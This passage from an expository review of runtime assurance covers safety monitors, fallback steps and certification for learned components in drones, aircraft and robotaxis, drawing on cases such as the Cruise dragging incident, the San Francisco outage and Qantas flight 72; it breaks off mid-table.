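A developer still has to decide whether a monitor is worth building. Removing the hazard during design may be cheaper, or the monitor may be so hard to verify that it saves nothing. *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, proposes a concept for this decision at NASA.

Assurance efficacy is how much a mitigation reduces the risk from a given hazard, compared with no mitigation. To choose between a mitigation during operation and conventional design evidence, developers would also weigh the cost, time and uncertainty of verifying each. The taxiing aircraft's boundary monitor should do well in this comparison because it addresses one hazard with one simple action. A system that chooses between several manoeuvres for several hazards might reduce more risk in total, but engineers would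 also have to verify how it chooses.

Neogi and colleagues warn against comparing mitigations simply by adding up their risk reductions. One mitigation might turn a fatal hazard into one that only reduces safety margins. Another might reduce total risk by more, mainly by addressing a nonfatal hazard. A developer who compared the totals would choose the second and leave the fatal hazard in place. Some pairs of mitigations can't be ranked, for example when one makes an accident less likely and the other makes it less severe.

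The case study is a small drone with a commercial autopilot. Separate software can make the autopilot hold position, return to base or land. Safeguard, a geofence function, has priority over the other sources of advice because NASA developed it to the highest assurance level in the system. If Safeguard gives an early warning, the drone hovers while the operator decides what to do, but if the warning is urgent, the drone lands at once.

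The team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases for this software. Of these, 472 were relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after the team removed duplicates. The team ran all 92, fixed the design errors they exposed and ran them again. Even a simple set of fallback actions can therefore take a lot of verification, although removing irrelevant and duplicate cases made the number manageable.

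The study does not compare this effort with the effort of assuring the autopilot itself, so it cannot show that the monitor took less work. Neogi and colleagues also advise caution about quantifying assurance efficacy, because risk estimates are hard to validate for systems that have not been built. For now, the concept is a useful list of things to compare, but a regulator could not use it to calculate how much credit a monitor deserves.

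### The naval refuelling box

In *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, Costello and Xu propose limiting the in-flight refuelling of an uncrewed aircraft to a small volume of air behind the tanker. The proposal is their own and not US Navy policy. The aircraft would refuel by pushing a probe into a drogue, a basket at the end of a trailing hose. The tip of the probe must arrive within four inches of the drogue's centre.

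Navy certification normally requires engineers to establish what an aircraft will do in every possible condition. Costello and Xu think this would take too much time and money for an autonomous aircraft, and suggest establishing what it will not do instead. They would clear a volume that includes the expected positions of the drogue and the aircraft during refueling. Inside this volume, the aircraft may behave in ways that nobody can predict exactly from its inputs.

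A monitor tracks the tip of the probe and projects its path forward. If the tip is about to leave the cleared volume, the monitor switches to predictable guidance, which takes the aircraft back to a waiting position 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue, where it can try again. As the certifiers learn more, they could enlarge the volume until it matches what they allow a qualified pilot.

This case differs from the remote drone route because the operation is not low-risk. Two aircraft fly close together, and a collision could kill the tanker's crew. The small volume mainly limits how much the engineers have to analyse. The aircraft's ability to back away also helps, but the monitor must react early enough to prevent a collision inside or just outside that volume.

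Costello and Xu present no flight-test data. Uncrewed aircraft had already refuelled in demonstrations, including a NASA and DARPA project in 2006 and the X-47 in 2015, but under temporary clearances, with many special precautions and human supervision. Experts from the Defense Department, NASA and industry considered the proposal a likely way to clear limited autonomous behaviour. The handling of emergencies, broken hardware, sensor limits and cyberattacks still needs work, and a monitor with the wrong probe position could fail in any of these cases.

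### Certifying one task at a time

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks. Under task-based certification, testers assess whether a system can carry out a particular task in the conditions where people will use it, and certify it for that task. The system gains further certifications as it matures, much as a trainee pilot does. The taxiing aircraft might first gain approval to move between two stands on a closed apron, and only later to approach a runway.

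The guidebook recommends runtime assurance during testing to prevent accidents, allow bolder experiments, shorten test cycles and provide data for certification.

They also list drawbacks of runtime assurance. The monitor makes the system more complex and uses computing power, and designers may struggle to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. They add that runtime assurance brings "additional V&V requirements" (verification and validation).

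The guidebook does not measure the benefits or drawbacks of a monitor, so it does not show whether one saves work overall. Most of the benefits are in testing, where a monitor makes it safer to collect evidence about the learned component. If a monitor lets the taxi network practise safely near a boundary line, the developers can learn much more about how the network behaves. That is a good reason to fit a monitor, but it does not mean the developers can skip the evidence.

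### From empty land to passenger aircraft

The main objection is that this argument barely applies to passenger aircraft. SORA rightly excludes the carriage of people. The remote drone is allowed to lose control once in 100 hours because there is hardly anyone below to hit, but an airliner puts its passengers at risk wherever it flies. A geofence can keep an airliner away from a city, but terminating the flight when it leaves the geofence would kill everyone on board.

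Supporters reply that operators can begin where mistakes do little harm, rather than with airliners, then collect experience and expand in steps. In an EASA example, an operator is approved at SAIL II for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the operator could move to SAIL III and areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, with everything else unchanged.

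EASA attaches conditions that are hard for a learned component to meet. The more populated area must not introduce new hazards unless the operator shows by test or analysis that it has dealt with them. For a network that uses a camera, gardens, washing lines and children's kites may all be new inputs, so thousands of good hours over farmland might be weak evidence of how it would behave there. Changes to the drone must also not undermine the earlier evidence, and retraining the network could well do that.

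The required hours also become impractical, and EASA does not consider this kind of testing feasible from SAIL IV upwards. If the pattern continued, SAIL VI would need about 3 million hours without a loss of control, and a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would need 3 billion. Authorities may let operators pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would then reach 3 million hours in about a year and 3 billion in about a thousand years, provided that nobody changed the software significantly.

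Operators can therefore expand the use of a learned component in steps from farmland to suburbs, but flight hours alone cannot justify its use on an airliner. The prospects are better for tasks in which the recovery function would also protect passengers. For example, full braking before a runway is as safe for passengers as for cargo, except that a few passengers may be bruised. An operator could count how often the monitor had to stop a cargo aircraft at quiet airfields, and much of that record would still apply to a passenger aircraft with the same network, brakes and markings. The monitor and brakes would still need level A assurance for use at a busy runway.

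## Graceful degradation and whether a safe fallback exists

Full braking works as a recovery function on the taxiway because a stopped aircraft can stay where it is. Once the cargo aircraft has taken off, its recovery function has to keep it flying until it reaches somewhere to land. Designers prepare for this with graceful degradation, which means giving up capability in planned steps after a fault or intervention rather than all at once.

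### The usual steps

For the cargo aircraft in flight, the steps might look like this.

| Step | When it starts | What it still needs | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A safety margin is shrinking | A working link and an attentive person | Nobody responds, or people learn to ignore frequent warnings |
| Restrict speed or authority | A sensor gets worse, or the network keeps coming close to a limit | Control, and a position accurate enough to enforce tighter limits | The flight takes longer, and an aeroplane that slows too much stalls |
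| Change to a simpler controller | The aircraft reaches a trigger threshold | Power, control, and a state from which the simpler controller can recover | The simpler controller may be unable to avoid other aircraft |
| Hold or divert | The planned flight is no longer safe, but the aircraft flies well | Position, clear airspace, and power for the wait or the detour | The aircraft uses up its reserves, or crosses a more populated area |
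| Land or stop | Reserves are low, or one more failure would end controlled flight | Control and clear ground | The ground is not clear, or the stopped aircraft blocks others |
| Terminate | Nothing else will keep the aircraft in its permitted area | A working cut-off and empty ground | The crash destroys the aircraft and may kill anyone below |

An intervention can start at any row. The taxiing aircraft's monitor, for example, goes straight to "stop". Later steps generally need less working equipment but tend to leave the vehicle in a worse place. A filing by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator includes a scale of five degraded states that follows this pattern. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it completed its trip under tighter limits and went back for repair. If a fault put the driving itself at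 risk, the car pulled over at the roadside. If the main driving system partly failed, a secondary system slowed the car and steered it away from places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car stopped in its lane.

A fallback step can also become unavailable while a vehicle waits. Suppose a drone has 200 seconds of battery left and is 1.2 kilometres from its landing site. At 10 metres per second, it needs 120 seconds to reach the site and perhaps 50 more to descend, so it can hover for only 30 seconds before it no longer has enough battery to land there.

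### Fail-safe, fail-operational and minimal risk

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault and needs nothing more to stay there. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, perhaps less well. The taxiing aircraft is fail-safe if its brakes hold it out of the way of other traffic. The Boeing 777's secondary flight controller is a fail-operational measure, because the aircraft must keep flying if the normal controller fails.

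Most vehicles have to keep operating for a while before they can reach a safe state, and the longer this takes, the more reliable the recovery function has to be. If a recovery function fails at random once in 100,000 hours, it would fail during about one in 90 million four-second stops on the taxiway, but during about one in 300,000 flights of 20 minutes to an airport.

An automated road vehicle that cannot or should not finish its trip tries to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk may be well above the minimum, and J3016 is not presented as a safety standard.

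### How NASA's drone chose a response

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have built a system that chooses between such steps in flight. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. The system runs on an eight-motor drone, separately from the commercial autopilot, and is part of the same work as the Safeguard geofence that Neogi and colleagues studied.

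About once a second, the system estimates the risk to people on the ground:

1. A Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain events by their probabilities, combines data on the autopilot, battery, motors and wind into a probability that the drone will lose control.
2. A second model predicts where the drone would crash if it lost control now.
3. A third combines the number of people there, the protection that roofs give them and the force of the impact into a probability of at least one serious injury or death.

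The system then looks up the response in a table, which serves as its risk tolerance.

| Chance of losing control | Casualty chance under 25% | 25 to 50% | 50 to 75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10 to 50% | Continue | Go to landing site | Go to landing site | Land now |
| 1 to 10% | Continue | Go to landing site | Go to landing site | Go to landing site |
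| Under 1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue, or refer to the operator |

The table is coarse. It allows a drone to continue with a 40% chance of losing control and a 20% chance of hurting somebody if it does, a combined risk of 8%. If those chances are 2% and 30%, the drone must divert, although the combined risk is only 0.6%. NASA's specialists also estimated the loss-of-control probabilities by judgement, and the team adjusted thresholds so that responses would occur during the tests. The table is therefore useful for ranking responses by urgency, but it does not establish for a regulator what risk is acceptable over a real city.

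Other hazards have fixed responses. If the drone loses navigation, it lands at once. If it loses its command link, it goes to the landing site. If it comes within 50 feet of a building, it hovers. When several hazards occur together, landing at once takes priority, followed by going to the landing site and then hovering. A separate function checks that the autopilot can carry out the chosen response. In the later version of the system, hovering requires healthy position and speed data, and going to the landing site also requires valid coordinates for the site. The drone may start an immediate landing from any state.

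For a flight in March 2022, the researchers added simulated crowds and buildings along a 1.6-kilometre route and recorded what the system would have done, without sending its commands to the autopilot. At one point the chance of losing control was 10% and the chance of a casualty was 31%, so the system recommended the landing site. Further on, a roof would have protected everyone at the predicted crash point, and the system recommended continuing. Then the estimated battery life fell below 120 seconds, and the system recommended landing immediately for the rest of the flight. The battery estimate was too noisy and still needed calibration, so this recommendation could well have been unnecessary.

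*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports on the full set of 115 flights. In the first 61, the system only logged its decisions, and in the other 54 it could command the autopilot. On one of those 54 flights, it made the drone hover twice near virtual buildings, sent it towards the landing site once, and started an immediate landing once. A pilot took over after each response and flew the drone past the hazard.

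The drone had no fault when the system told it to land immediately. A simulated high wind had raised the assumed chance of losing control, and the drone was over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two buildings. The table accounts for the people a crash would hit, but not those a controlled landing would hit. Landing gently on a crowd is safer than falling on it, but the table cannot be used to assess whether flying on for a few more seconds to clear ground would have been safer still.

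On another flight the battery really was low. The system commanded an immediate landing, but the pilot stopped the descent, had the ground operator confirm the reading, and flew the drone back towards its launch point to land.

The flights are good evidence that the system could detect the planned hazards, rank them and send a command in time. They provide little evidence about the recoveries, since the researchers did not set out to assess how the autopilot flew after it changed mode. The researchers also did not damage the motors or the autopilot, to avoid losing the drone. Ancel and colleagues say their virtual hazards gave good verification results but "did not achieve full validation".

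The biggest gap is that the commercial autopilot carries out every recovery. If its regular status signal stops for more than ten seconds, the system treats the autopilot as failed, and can then only command that same autopilot to land. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full runtime assurance design would have an independent, highly assured controller for this case.

NASA's risk estimate also leaves out how well a learned component is working. It would reflect a failing motor but not a neural network that was misreading a camera image. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that can include this. The method traces how a hazard could get past each safeguard and adjusts the odds using monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs to a neural network. In 600 runs of a car simulator, the estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions.

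### Landing an aeroplane automatically

A multirotor drone can at least hover or descend where it is. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it needs a recovery function that can find a runway, fly there and land.

Regulators have certified a function that does all of this. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the FAA approved Garmin's emergency landing system for a single-engine turboprop in September 2026. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, passengers can start the system with a button. It then chooses an airport, navigates there, talks to air traffic control and the passengers, lands, and shuts down the engine.

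This undermines the claim that an aeroplane in flight can never have an assured fallback, but such a fallback has to do much more than the taxiing aircraft's recovery function, which has to meet a few braking requirements. It needs working engines, flight controls and navigation, a suitable runway within range, and software for a whole approach and landing. When a pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft is usually still in working order, but a learned controller might already have put it into a steep dive or flown it beyond range of any runway. The monitor would have to intervene before either happened.

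If a conventional system on an uncrewed cargo aircraft can do all this, the learned system has less left to do, perhaps planning efficient routes or taxiing in traffic. Runtime assurance could still reduce the evidence needed for those tasks, but the overall reduction would be smaller than on the taxiway.

### A fallback that made a crash worse

The road cases show that a fallback can cause harm when it depends on a wrong assumption. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, it pulled forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her with it.

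The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The engineering firm Exponent investigated for Cruise, which published a redacted version of the analysis. The software selected its response to a collision partly based on the location of the impact. It should have classified this collision as frontal and made an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose to pull over to the outermost lane.

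The car was already in that lane, so the manoeuvre should never have started, but the car's map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The fallback ran as built but used two pieces of wrong information. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

Before pulling over, the vehicle must confirm that the space around and beneath it is clear. In this case, the event that called for the fallback also made this hard to confirm. Testing the manoeuvre only after simulated computer faults, with the sensors working and nobody near the car, would not reveal the problem.

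A much cruder check limited the harm. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and after about four seconds of movement the software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it didn't need the information that the main software had got wrong, although it did not identify a person and came far too late to prevent the injuries.

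Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds, but by then it was already in motion. He speculates that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of the driverless software, with an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that would be once every 100 to 1,000 days. A rare fallback error can therefore matter a great deal in a large fleet.

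### When a whole fleet stops

Staying stopped has its own dangers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

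In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the peak of the outage. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car may have stopped several times. The authority also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

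A single robotaxi waiting at a dark intersection is fairly safe because it is stationary and other drivers can usually go around it. Most of the harm came from the number of cars and from what they blocked, so a safety case that considered one car at a time could have missed it. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an article from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

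Remote help also has a capacity limit. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds per request and together answer 40 a minute. On a normal day with 10 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Waymo's real figures are unknown because it declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

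The staffing calculation assumes that cars need help at different times, just as the reliability calculation for two pumps assumes that they fail independently. A power cut breaks this assumption because it affects every car in the area at once, and it can also cut the cars off from help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, although Waymo's own explanation concerns the backlog and does not mention the networks.

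Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right about the backlog, but requiring cars to request confirmation was a design decision, which Waymo has since changed. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation. This removes the shared bottleneck from the fallback, but one mistaken alert could affect every car, so Waymo needs good evidence about how it decides to send one.

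Aircraft fleets could have the same problem. If interference blocked satellite navigation across a city, every delivery drone might try to land at once. If a command network failed, they might all head for the same few landing sites, and the first to arrive could leave no room for the rest. NASA's flight reports describe a single drone, so they cannot show how the drone's priority rules would work for hundreds.

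### Human takeover

Many designs rely on a person as the final recovery function. In Exponent's review of research on drivers, attentive drivers respond to a hazard they expect in about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average, and to an unexpected one at night in about 2 to 3 seconds. These people were already driving, while someone who has been watching several vehicles or doing another job must first work out what is happening.

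If a person took even three seconds to notice an alarm and start braking the aircraft while it taxied at 10 metres per second, the trigger distance on dry concrete would grow from 27 metres to 57. The monitor would then interrupt many more approaches that were going well.

Remote help can also take far longer than that. During the San Francisco outage, city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold.

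A person is therefore much more useful after the vehicle has reached a stable state than in getting it there. In NASA's tests, the drone hovered first, and the pilot then decided how to get past the building. The taxiing aircraft brakes first, and a remote operator releases it when the way is clear. If a design needs a person to act in time, the designers can ask what happens if nobody does, as Skoog and Hook did for their 70-degree bank limit.

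### What must hold for each step to count

A safety case can rely on a step only if the vehicle can still carry it out after the event that makes it necessary. Designers therefore have to show different things for each step.

| Step | What the designers must show |
|---|---|
| Warn | A person has the time and the authority to act, and another step protects the vehicle if they do not |
| Restrict speed or authority | An assured component enforces the new limit, and the limit actually reduces the hazard |
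| Change to a simpler controller | The controller does not depend on the sensor, map or computer that failed, and takes over within its recoverable set |
| Hold or divert | Reserves cover the longest wait or detour, including when the whole fleet needs the same help or landing site |
| Land or stop | The vehicle can tell that the space is clear after the triggering event, and can stay there without endangering or blocking others |
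| Terminate | No single failure can disable both the controller and the cut-off, and the area where the vehicle comes down is empty |

During each fallback step, the vehicle must still be able to reach the next one if the current step fails, and the last step must end in a state the vehicle can maintain for as long as necessary. Designers then have to back this up by testing how often each recovery succeeds.

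On the taxiway, the fallback chain can be as short as braking and waiting for the operator. For the cargo aircraft in cruise, it might be switching to a conventional autopilot, diverting, and landing automatically, which fails wherever no suitable runway is within range. On those parts of the route, the monitor has nothing safe to switch to, so they fall outside the runtime assurance coverage, and the monitor cannot justify reducing the evidence about the learned controller there.

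## Whether the monitor can recognise danger with imperfect sensors

A fallback helps only if the monitor recognises the danger in time to start it. Danger is much easier to recognise at the surveyed runway boundary than when a baggage cart has been left on the taxiway, because the monitor may need a second neural network to detect the cart.

Collins Aerospace raised this problem with its own approach, asking in its slides whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

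### Measurable limits and semantic limits

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that traditional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and express the hazard as a rule, as with limits on altitude, position and speed. Other limits are semantic, meaning they depend on what something is. Computer vision is hard to monitor because no straightforward alternative to a neural network could check its output.

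| Limit | What the monitor needs | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above a set altitude | An altitude reading | A faulty sensor |
| Stop before a surveyed boundary | Position, speed and a map | A false satellite position or an outdated map |
| Stay on a taxiway that nobody has surveyed | A way to recognise the edge | Snow, shadows or worn paint |
| Avoid obstacles | A way to tell an obstacle from a harmless mark or reflection | A dark cart on wet concrete |
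| Keep away from people | A way to recognise a person | Someone crouching behind a wheel |

Designers can sometimes turn a semantic limit into a measurable one. If they survey the taxiway, for example, the monitor can compare the aircraft's position with the stored position of the taxiway's edge instead of recognising the edge in an image. This does not work for objects that arrive after the survey, such as a cart.

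In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggested that developers could begin with highly critical functions, up to level A, if the network had only a few numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values. He excluded images, and described perception as a strength of neural networks but also the hardest use to verify. A monitor that needs a vision network would therefore be among the uses for which Cofer thought high assurance was furthest away.

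### False data on Qantas flight 72

Even when a limit is measurable, a monitor can check it only as accurately as the sensors measure it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers twice pushed the nose down. The first push threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

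According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the three units that supply air data had started sending false spikes. The computers accepted some of these as real values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was nowhere near one.

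The computers did check the data. Their procedure worked like this:

1. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units.
2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit.
4. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of units 1 and 2 for one sample, without first comparing it with unit 3.

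A single short spike did no harm, but the computers accepted a second spike if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first one began. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first dive, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26. Two protective functions then responded together, adding 4 and 6 degrees of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

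These functions did the same job as a runtime assurance manager, though they involved no machine learning. Airbus had reviewed, analysed, simulated and tested the design in 1991 and 1992 without finding the flaw.

The flaw had caused only this one accident in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB judged the effect hazardous rather than catastrophic, and its frequency within the certification limit. That limit, one hazardous failure per ten million hours, would allow nearly three such events in that time. A monitor can therefore meet its numerical target and still seriously injure people by intervening needlessly. Designers must count needless interventions that cause harm as failures of the monitor.

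Airbus had limited that harm, so the same fault could not have pushed the aircraft into the ground during landing. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected any unit that had given false readings for more than one second. The other function was inactive at the low speeds of an approach.

Voting between three sensors can also fail in a way that did not occur in the accident. According to the ATSB, if two units had given similar false values at the same time, the computers would have rejected the correct one. Airbus had identified this case during development and considered it extremely improbable. Airbus later redesigned the procedure to prevent a repeat of the accident.

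### The Collins taxiing demonstration

All three units on the A330 were of the same kind. Collins Aerospace used different kinds of sensors when it demonstrated runtime assurance for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

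A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller steered accordingly. The runtime assurance system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. Three monitors made their own estimates of the distance:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. This was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looked for the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or had the larger estimated error, and it could also reset the GPS estimate.
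- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It was the last resort if both of the others were unavailable.

A constant error in GPS velocity makes the position error grow in proportion to time, but a constant error in measured acceleration makes it grow with the square of the time. For example, a velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 3 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared also puts it off by half a metre after 10 seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap in GPS, such as when a terminal building blocks the signal, but cannot guide a whole taxi route.

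A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence in its estimate. A second component then compared the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping position with the limits, and issued one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The SLOW command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. With the braking figures for dry concrete, slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second reduces the trigger distance from 27 metres to 10.

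The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that they were correct. The proof covers the choice between monitors, but not whether a monitor's reported confidence is justified. If the GPS monitor underestimated its error, a correct selector would still choose the wrong source.

The team deliberately trained the network badly to produce dangerous behaviour. They trained one version only on morning images and had it taxi at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. With monitoring switched on, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before the bad steering became unsafe. The team concludes in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the architecture can keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

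The slides are good evidence that the design can work, but they do not establish how reliable it is, because they show individual runs and give no rates of missed detections or needless stops. The task also suited the approach, because a monitor can measure the distance from a centreline in several ways without a neural network, but none of the three position monitors would have detected a baggage cart.

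A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data. Collins used it to decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. This was a sensible use of a less certain monitor, because the position monitors could intervene again if it was wrong.

In a similar NASA project, the monitor has a harder decision. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes two networks that do the same job in a flight simulator. One has a small bias on one side of the centreline. The other does better there but makes large errors further out on the opposite side. If the active network performs badly, the monitor can switch to the other, and it uses a conventional fallback only if neither is good enough.

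The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it relies partly on an earlier statistical analysis of where each network works well. That analysis is itself evidence about the learned components. Choosing between networks this way may make the system more useful, but it increases the evidence developers must provide about the networks.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

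When sensors cannot measure the danger directly, a monitor can check for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. Dario and colleagues divide monitors for learned components into three types and demonstrate them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first one checks the operating conditions against fixed rules. In the landing example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on an approach path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits for roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these, and can also use them to find problems in the training data. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images met the rules.

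The second type looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The demonstration measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects the image if any value is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. If each check rejected 1% of ordinary images and the checks were independent, the four together would reject nearly 4%. At thirty frames a second, that is more than one false alarm a second, so a real system would have to wait for several alarms in a row, which would delay its response.

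The third type looks for signs of failure in the network itself, such as unusual internal signals, low confidence, or an object that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Dario and colleagues distinguish this from detecting unfamiliar inputs because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

Low detector confidence is a poor warning of missed objects. As *TRIM* (2026) points out, object detectors can be confidently wrong, and a detector that misses an object may produce no detection, leaving the monitor no confidence score to check. If the network misses a cart on a taxiway, the monitor may receive the same output as it would for an empty taxiway.

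*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured how well monitors could identify images in which a detector had missed a person. The detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 everyday photographs. Each monitor's score was the chance that it would pick out the photograph with a missed person when given one with and one without, so guessing would score 50%. Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, which made them almost useless for this purpose.

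The team then trained a monitor on the detector's successes and failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a second large vision network. It scored 92.9%, and 80.3% on a separate set of images that included drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad weather.

That is a big improvement, but the detector still missed many people. The team set the monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of good photographs. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across all the unfamiliar styles, the average was 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results do not support that.

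These rates would not apply to an aircraft, because its camera and detector would suit the task better, and because everyday photographs include many people who are tiny or partly hidden. The comparison between monitors is more informative, because the successful one needed thousands of labelled examples and a second neural network. A braking check is attractive because ordinary methods can certify it, but that monitor would be very hard to certify the same way.

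*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a monitor of a driving network. The monitor caught over 93% of the failures and missed two, which implies about 30 failures in total, and it raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. This suggests that a monitor tuned to one system can do much better than a general test for unfamiliar images. But zero false alarms in 100 scenarios is still compatible with a rate of about 3%, and 30 failures are far too few to support a claim about rare events.

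### When two situations look almost the same

Better monitors will improve on these figures, but only up to a limit. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that such a limit applies to every monitor whenever two situations need different decisions but produce similar observations.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's camera shows a dark patch ahead at dusk. It may be a puddle, in which case the aircraft can safely continue, or it may be a baggage cart, in which case it cannot. The theorem relates three quantities:

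- The unsafe-admission risk is the chance that the monitor lets the aircraft continue when the cart is there.
- The loss of usefulness is the chance that the monitor refuses to let it continue when there is only a puddle.
- The distinguishability is the largest difference that the two situations can make to the probability of any observation or test result. It is 0 if the observations are statistically identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

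The result is

unsafe-admission risk + loss of usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

The proof is short. Suppose the distinguishability is 0.1 and the designers accept an unsafe-admission risk of 0.01.

1. If the cart is there, the monitor allows the aircraft to continue at most 1% of the time.
2. The decision depends on the observations, so replacing the cart with a puddle can raise this probability by at most 10 percentage points, to 11%.
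3. The monitor therefore stops the aircraft for the puddle at least 89% of the time.

The loss of usefulness is at least 0.89, whatever the monitor's design. The table gives the minimum share of needless stops for other values.

| Distinguishability | If the monitor may miss 1 cart in 100 | If it may miss 1 cart in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
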